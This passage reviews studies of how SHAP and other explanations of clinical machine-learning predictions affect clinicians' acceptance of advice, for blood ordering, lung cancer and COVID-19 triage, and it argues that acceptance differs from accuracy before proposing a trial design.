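*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, is one of the few experiments that separate the effect of SHAP from that of the prediction. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They read short patient cases, made a decision about each, saw the system's advice and decided again. The advice came in three formats, with six cases for each: the result alone, the result with SHAP, and the result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. The researchers varied the order of the formats to balance out practice effects.

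They measured acceptance by weight of advice, which is usually defined as

weight of advice = (second decision − first decision) / (advice − first decision).

Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood and the system recommends six. If the surgeon stays at two, the weight is 0. Moving to four gives 0.5, and moving to six gives 1.

| | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
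|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, everyone (approximate) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Usability score, everyone (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

SHAP raised the average weight by about 0.11, and the clinical interpretation added about as much again. Faculty, the most senior doctors, gave the bare result the least weight and changed their weighting the most when they saw an explanation. For fellows, the differences between formats were not statistically significant, but there were only about nine fellows. The format made little difference to the weight given by doctors in surgical departments (0.48, 0.50 and 0.58), while in emergency departments the weight rose from 0.43 to 0.83.

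Clinicians always saw the clinical interpretation together with the SHAP chart, so the experiment can't show whether the interpretation would have worked just as well alone.

The model behind the advice appears to be pMSBOS-TS, a system for ordering blood before chest surgery, because *Assessing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of a New System in Clinical Workflows* (Park, Ock and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment when describing that system. The model is a tree ensemble that Hur, Yoo and colleagues (2024) built with extreme gradient boosting on data from 7,843 operations, as reported in *Development, validation, and usability evaluation of machine learning algorithms*. It predicted blood use better than the calculated version of a standard ordering schedule, but explained only about 40% of the variation between patients.

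### Why greater acceptance is not greater accuracy

The formula for weight of advice doesn't include the amount of blood the patient needed. If the surgeon's plan of two units was right and the advice of six was wrong, moving to six still scores a perfect 1. The model leaves 60% of the variation unexplained, so some of its advice will be far from the right amount. It is unclear whether any vignette contained wrong advice, and the acceptance figures do not separate good advice from bad. They show that explanations made clinicians follow the system more, but not that clinicians ordered blood more accurately.

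An invented example shows how far clinicians' acceptance of a model's advice can differ from their accuracy. A model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 patients and is right for 70 of them. A clinician makes the right call by accepting the advice when it is right or rejecting it when it is wrong.

| What the clinician sees | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | All advice accepted | Correct decisions |
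|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 80% | 60% | 74% | 68 |
| With an explanation that only persuades | 90% | 90% | 90% | 66 |
| With an explanation that exposes errors | 90% | 30% | 72% | 84 |

Clinicians accept predictions most often when they see the persuasive explanation, but they also make the fewest correct decisions with it. The explanation that exposes errors slightly lowers overall acceptance, so it would rank last in a study that measured only acceptance.

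### Better predictions in lung cancer?

*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' decisions with the patients' outcomes. Twenty oncologists, half of them lung cancer specialists, each assessed ten patients treated with immunotherapy, for a total of 200 assessments. They predicted whether the treatment would control the cancer (shrink it or keep it stable) and how long the patient would live. They first used only the patient's data and any available images, then predicted again after seeing the model's output with global and local SHAP explanations.

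Sensitivity, the share of patients with controlled disease whom the doctors identified correctly, rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.65, and the share of survival predictions in the correct range rose from 16.5% to 22.5%.

A doctor who predicted success for everyone would also have had an accuracy of 0.65, because the treatment controlled the disease in 65 of the 100 patients. The published figures imply that, before seeing the model's output, the oncologists recognized only about 29% of the patients whose cancer progressed, and about 24% afterwards. Much of the gain in sensitivity came from the oncologists predicting success more often. In a second analysis by Prelaj and colleagues, the improvement in these predictions was not statistically significant.

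The study also can't isolate the effect of the explanation, because the doctors saw the prediction and the SHAP plots together. They might have improved just as much with the prediction alone, and some might have changed their minds because they looked at the case twice. The models were a logistic regression and a Cox regression (a standard model for survival times), not tree ensembles.

Most worryingly, the oncologists often followed the model when it was wrong. They adopted 74.5% of its correct suggestions, but the lung cancer specialists also followed 72.2% of its incorrect ones, and the other oncologists followed 63.6%. We would expect a much larger gap if SHAP had helped them tell good suggestions from bad. Agreement between specialists and non-specialists increased considerably, but doctors who follow the same advice will agree even when it is wrong.

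### Agreeing with predictions that were wrong

Bergomi and colleagues compared SHAP, AraucanaXAI (the method that fits a small tree around the patient) and a Bayesian network, and deliberately included wrong advice. They used SHAP and AraucanaXAI to explain a gradient-boosted model. The Bayesian network needed no separate explanation method because clinicians can inspect its explicit probability links between variables. Ten clinicians, five from emergency medicine and five from infectious diseases, each reviewed ten real patients with COVID-19 and said whether they agreed with the prediction of hospital or home care.

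Half of the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some would be, yet they agreed with 86% of all the predictions on average. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. Agreement tended to rise with years of experience, and the three clinicians who were familiar with AI agreed less often than average. The sample is far too small to establish either pattern, but the results don't support the idea that senior doctors are harder to mislead.

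The 86% is hard to interpret for three reasons. First, a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the decision doctors made during the pandemic, and some of those decisions could reasonably have gone the other way. Two clinicians who thought aloud during the task seemed to find the wrongly predicted cases harder. Second, everyone saw the five correct predictions first, which could have built trust before the errors began. Third, the clinicians gave their verdict after seeing all three explanations, and nobody saw a prediction without one. Bergomi and colleagues are right to see a risk of overreliance, but the study can't show that the explanations caused it.

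Their findings on preferences are more informative. Infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of their assessments, but emergency doctors preferred it in only 44% and chose AraucanaXAI in 36%. One emergency doctor said its trees resembled the flowcharts familiar from emergency work. The two clinicians who thought aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP explanation and more than 30 on each AraucanaXAI tree. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the extra effort might encourage more critical thinking. That is possible, but in this study the two clinicians spent extra time on wrongly predicted cases without disagreeing more.

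### What clinicians wanted

*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of what hospital staff thought of explained predictions. Staff wanted short summaries, simple plots, clear colours and the patient's own data next to the explanation. They also found explanations that combined similar inputs easier to read, which is another reason to show creatinine and urea as one bar for kidney function. A participant in a study of paediatric intensive care complained about "the mental gymnastics you'd have to do" at three in the morning.

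According to the review, staff mainly used explanations to check the system's output, and they were more willing to accept a result that matched their own view of the case. Such checking is sensible up to a point, but it won't catch a mistake that the doctor and the model both make.

Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. The interviewees saw three explanations of the same prediction: SHAP, a counterfactual and an Anchor. A counterfactual describes a change in the inputs that would change the prediction, such as "with normal creatinine, the predicted risk would be 0.20 instead of 0.60" for the invented patient. An Anchor is a short rule, and the prediction nearly always stays the same when the rule's conditions are met. The interviewees generally preferred SHAP for its graphics, valued the counterfactual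 because it suggested action, and found the Anchor superficial. Haas and colleagues recommend a quick overview with optional detail, which seems better suited to a busy ward than a full list of attributions.

The UK's medicines regulator brought together clinicians, regulators and data scientists to discuss models of heart attack risk, including a random forest. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* describes the four workshops, which used data on 10,000 synthetic patients. The forest performed best by a wide margin. Of the people it classified as high risk, 83% had a heart attack in the data, compared with 46% for logistic regression. The paper recommends choosing an interpretable model if it performs as well as a complex one, but here the interpretable model performed worse, so the group faced a choice between accuracy and simplicity.

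The group also considered a pilot study in which clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy rose when they used local explanations. It still had safety concerns about overreliance, particularly from a legal perspective. It wanted global and counterfactual explanations as well as local ones, and training for their users.

### When two explanations conflict

SHAP and LIME can rank a patient's inputs differently, and clinicians who see the conflict might lose trust. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) raised this with seven doctors and seven nurses who work in Australian intensive care. They used a system that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead, and showed the clinicians the three main factors from each of two explanation methods.

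For one patient, the first method's leading factor was the vital sign that later set off the hospital's alarm, while the second method did not list it. For another patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently. Such conflicts did not greatly concern the participants, as long as the alerts were accurate. They considered explanations important for building trust in a new tool, but less important once they had seen how well it performed.

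This attitude is reasonable for an alarm whose main purpose is to bring someone to the bedside, because a nurse who checks the patient will measure all the vital signs anyway. Using the top factor to choose a treatment would be riskier. Rahman and colleagues also showed only cases in which the prediction was correct, but clinicians responding to an alert don't yet know whether it is accurate. The interviews therefore don't show how clinicians would respond if conflicting explanations accompanied a false alarm.

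### What readers misunderstood

Clinicians often prefer SHAP because it looks simple, but health professionals in the studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed had difficulty interpreting SHAP plots. The units of SHAP values were also unclear in the German interviews, which is unsurprising when the same bar could be in percentage points or log-odds. Park and colleagues discussed the blood-ordering system with 14 doctors, nurses and blood bank staff. Many still described it as a "black box", and their understanding was limited despite its explanation functions.

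In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024), Rago, Palfi and colleagues tested medical students and members of the public, who stood in for patients. Participants read explanations of predictions from QCancer, a regression model of cancer risk. Some explanations were SHAP charts, and others used Occlusion-1, which changes one input at a time to a healthy baseline value and reports how much the prediction falls.

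People felt they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more than SHAP charts, but only when Occlusion-1 was presented as text. The format therefore seems to have mattered more than the explanation method. A hospital deciding how to display SHAP values should probably test a written version before looking for a new algorithm.

Text explanations can also confuse patients who try to add up the numbers, even when each statement is correct. In one example, a 65-year-old woman had a predicted cancer risk of 31.9%. The explanation attributed 30.8 percentage points to difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to age, 22.1 to indigestion, and smaller amounts to three other inputs. These total about 108 points, more than three times the predicted risk, because the method counts joint effects repeatedly.

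### Did they take attributions as causes?

These studies give indirect evidence on whether doctors try to treat the input with the longest bar, because they mostly recorded opinions and predictions. They do suggest that doctors are strongly tempted to do so. Staff in Van Dort and colleagues' review wanted information they could act on. In Bergomi and colleagues' study, SHAP received the highest ratings for helping clinicians make a proper decision about the patient, although a SHAP value doesn't measure the effect of any decision.

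Counterfactuals make the mistake even easier because they are phrased as changes. The UK paper suggests that they can show clinicians and patients how to alter risk factors and so reverse a poor outlook. This goes too far because a forest trained on patient records can show only how its own prediction would change. Haas and colleagues value counterfactuals as an action-oriented explanation but warn that using them to choose treatment steps requires constraints and careful interpretation. At a minimum, a display should not propose impossible changes, such as a lower age, or present a change in a blood result as if it were a treatment.

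### Do explanations catch errors or add persuasion?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that an explanation shows which inputs mattered to the model but leaves the clinician to judge whether the model used them sensibly, and that people tend to assume it did. They concluded that clinicians can't rely on explanations to justify a decision about one patient, and that hospitals should focus on testing models thoroughly. They still thought explanations were useful for examining how a model behaves overall.

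Haas and colleagues later defended explanations of single predictions, arguing that clinicians can use them for a local plausibility check, in which they compare the model's reasoning with their own knowledge, notice possible errors and decide when to overrule it. Sceptics have replied that many arguments for requiring explanations are based on the assumption that an unexplained model makes the decision by itself, when a clinician still has to make it.

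A plausibility check can catch some errors that are visible in the inputs or in how the model uses them. If someone typed the invented patient's creatinine incorrectly, a large bar for creatinine would draw the doctor's attention to the wrong number. In the pneumonia data, a negative bar for asthma would look odd to a doctor.

But many wrong predictions don't look wrong in this way. Even if the invented model is perfectly calibrated, 40 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 0.60 will not have the complication. SHAP gives all 100 the same explanation because they have the same inputs, so even a well-trained doctor couldn't use that chart to pick out the 40.

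To do better, the doctor needs information that the model lacks. Staff Park and colleagues interviewed pointed out that the blood-ordering algorithm does not receive information about a patient's earlier transfusion reactions or need for rare blood. A SHAP chart has no bar for an input the model never received. A list of reasons that looks complete could discourage a doctor from asking what is missing, although these studies did not test that.

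The experimental results are mixed. Haas and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists who saw heat maps of the important areas in an image were more accurate than those who saw only the prediction, but overruled the model's incorrect outputs less often. An explanation can improve average accuracy by increasing clinicians' trust in a good model, while making them less likely to correct its remaining errors.

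Explanations don't always increase clinicians' trust in a prediction or their use of it. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* compared predictions with and without an explanation and found no significant change in health professionals' trust, satisfaction or understanding. In another experiment, physicians estimated patients' chances of survival, then received advice from a system that either did or did not explain its advice. The weight they gave the advice did not differ significantly between the two systems. Rago and colleagues also cite a study of British general practitioners in which a chart of each input's weight didn't increase trust in QCancer or use of its advice.

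Current evidence favours the sceptics on decisions for individual patients. Explanations sometimes increase acceptance, and clinicians who see them still follow a large share of wrong advice. Good evidence that explanations make clinicians reject more of the wrong advice would change this conclusion, but the studies here do not provide it.

### What a trial would need

To separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, a trial would have to randomly assign clinicians, or the cases they see, to at least four conditions:

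- a second look at the case without any advice
- the prediction alone
- the prediction with its real explanation
- the prediction with a sham explanation, such as the same SHAP values randomly reassigned to different inputs

The first condition shows how much clinicians improve just by reconsidering the case. Comparing the second and third conditions gives the effect of adding an explanation, and the sham condition shows whether the explanation's content matters. If clinicians respond to shuffled bars as they do to real ones, the mere presence of the chart is persuading them. A sham explanation would be unacceptable in actual patient care, so this part of the trial should use past cases with known outcomes.

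Some of the advice must be wrong, and the researchers must know which. For example, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) gave 19 intensive care physicians both safe and unsafe recommendations with explanations and tracked where the physicians looked. The errors should appear in random order and about as often as the real model makes them, since people are likely to be more suspicious of a system that is wrong half the time. They should also be of different kinds, such as a mistyped blood result, a misleading pattern in the model and a fact missing from its inputs, because an explanation may expose one kind and not another.

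The main outcome in a trial of these explanations should be the accuracy of clinicians' final decisions, with each kind of mistake weighted by the harm it would cause. The trial should report separately how often clinicians accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice, and treat trust and usability as secondary outcomes.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing studies, such as the lung cancer study, which had 200 assessments in total. Suppose an explanation reduces the acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 390 decisions on wrong advice in each condition. If the model is wrong about one patient in five, they would need nearly 2,000 decisions per condition, and more still because decisions by the same clinician tend to be alike.

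Prelaj and colleagues plan a randomized trial of their tool in practice. Comparing the complete tool with usual care can show whether it helps patients, which is the more urgent question. To show whether the SHAP plots contribute anything, the trial would also need a group of doctors who see the prediction without them.
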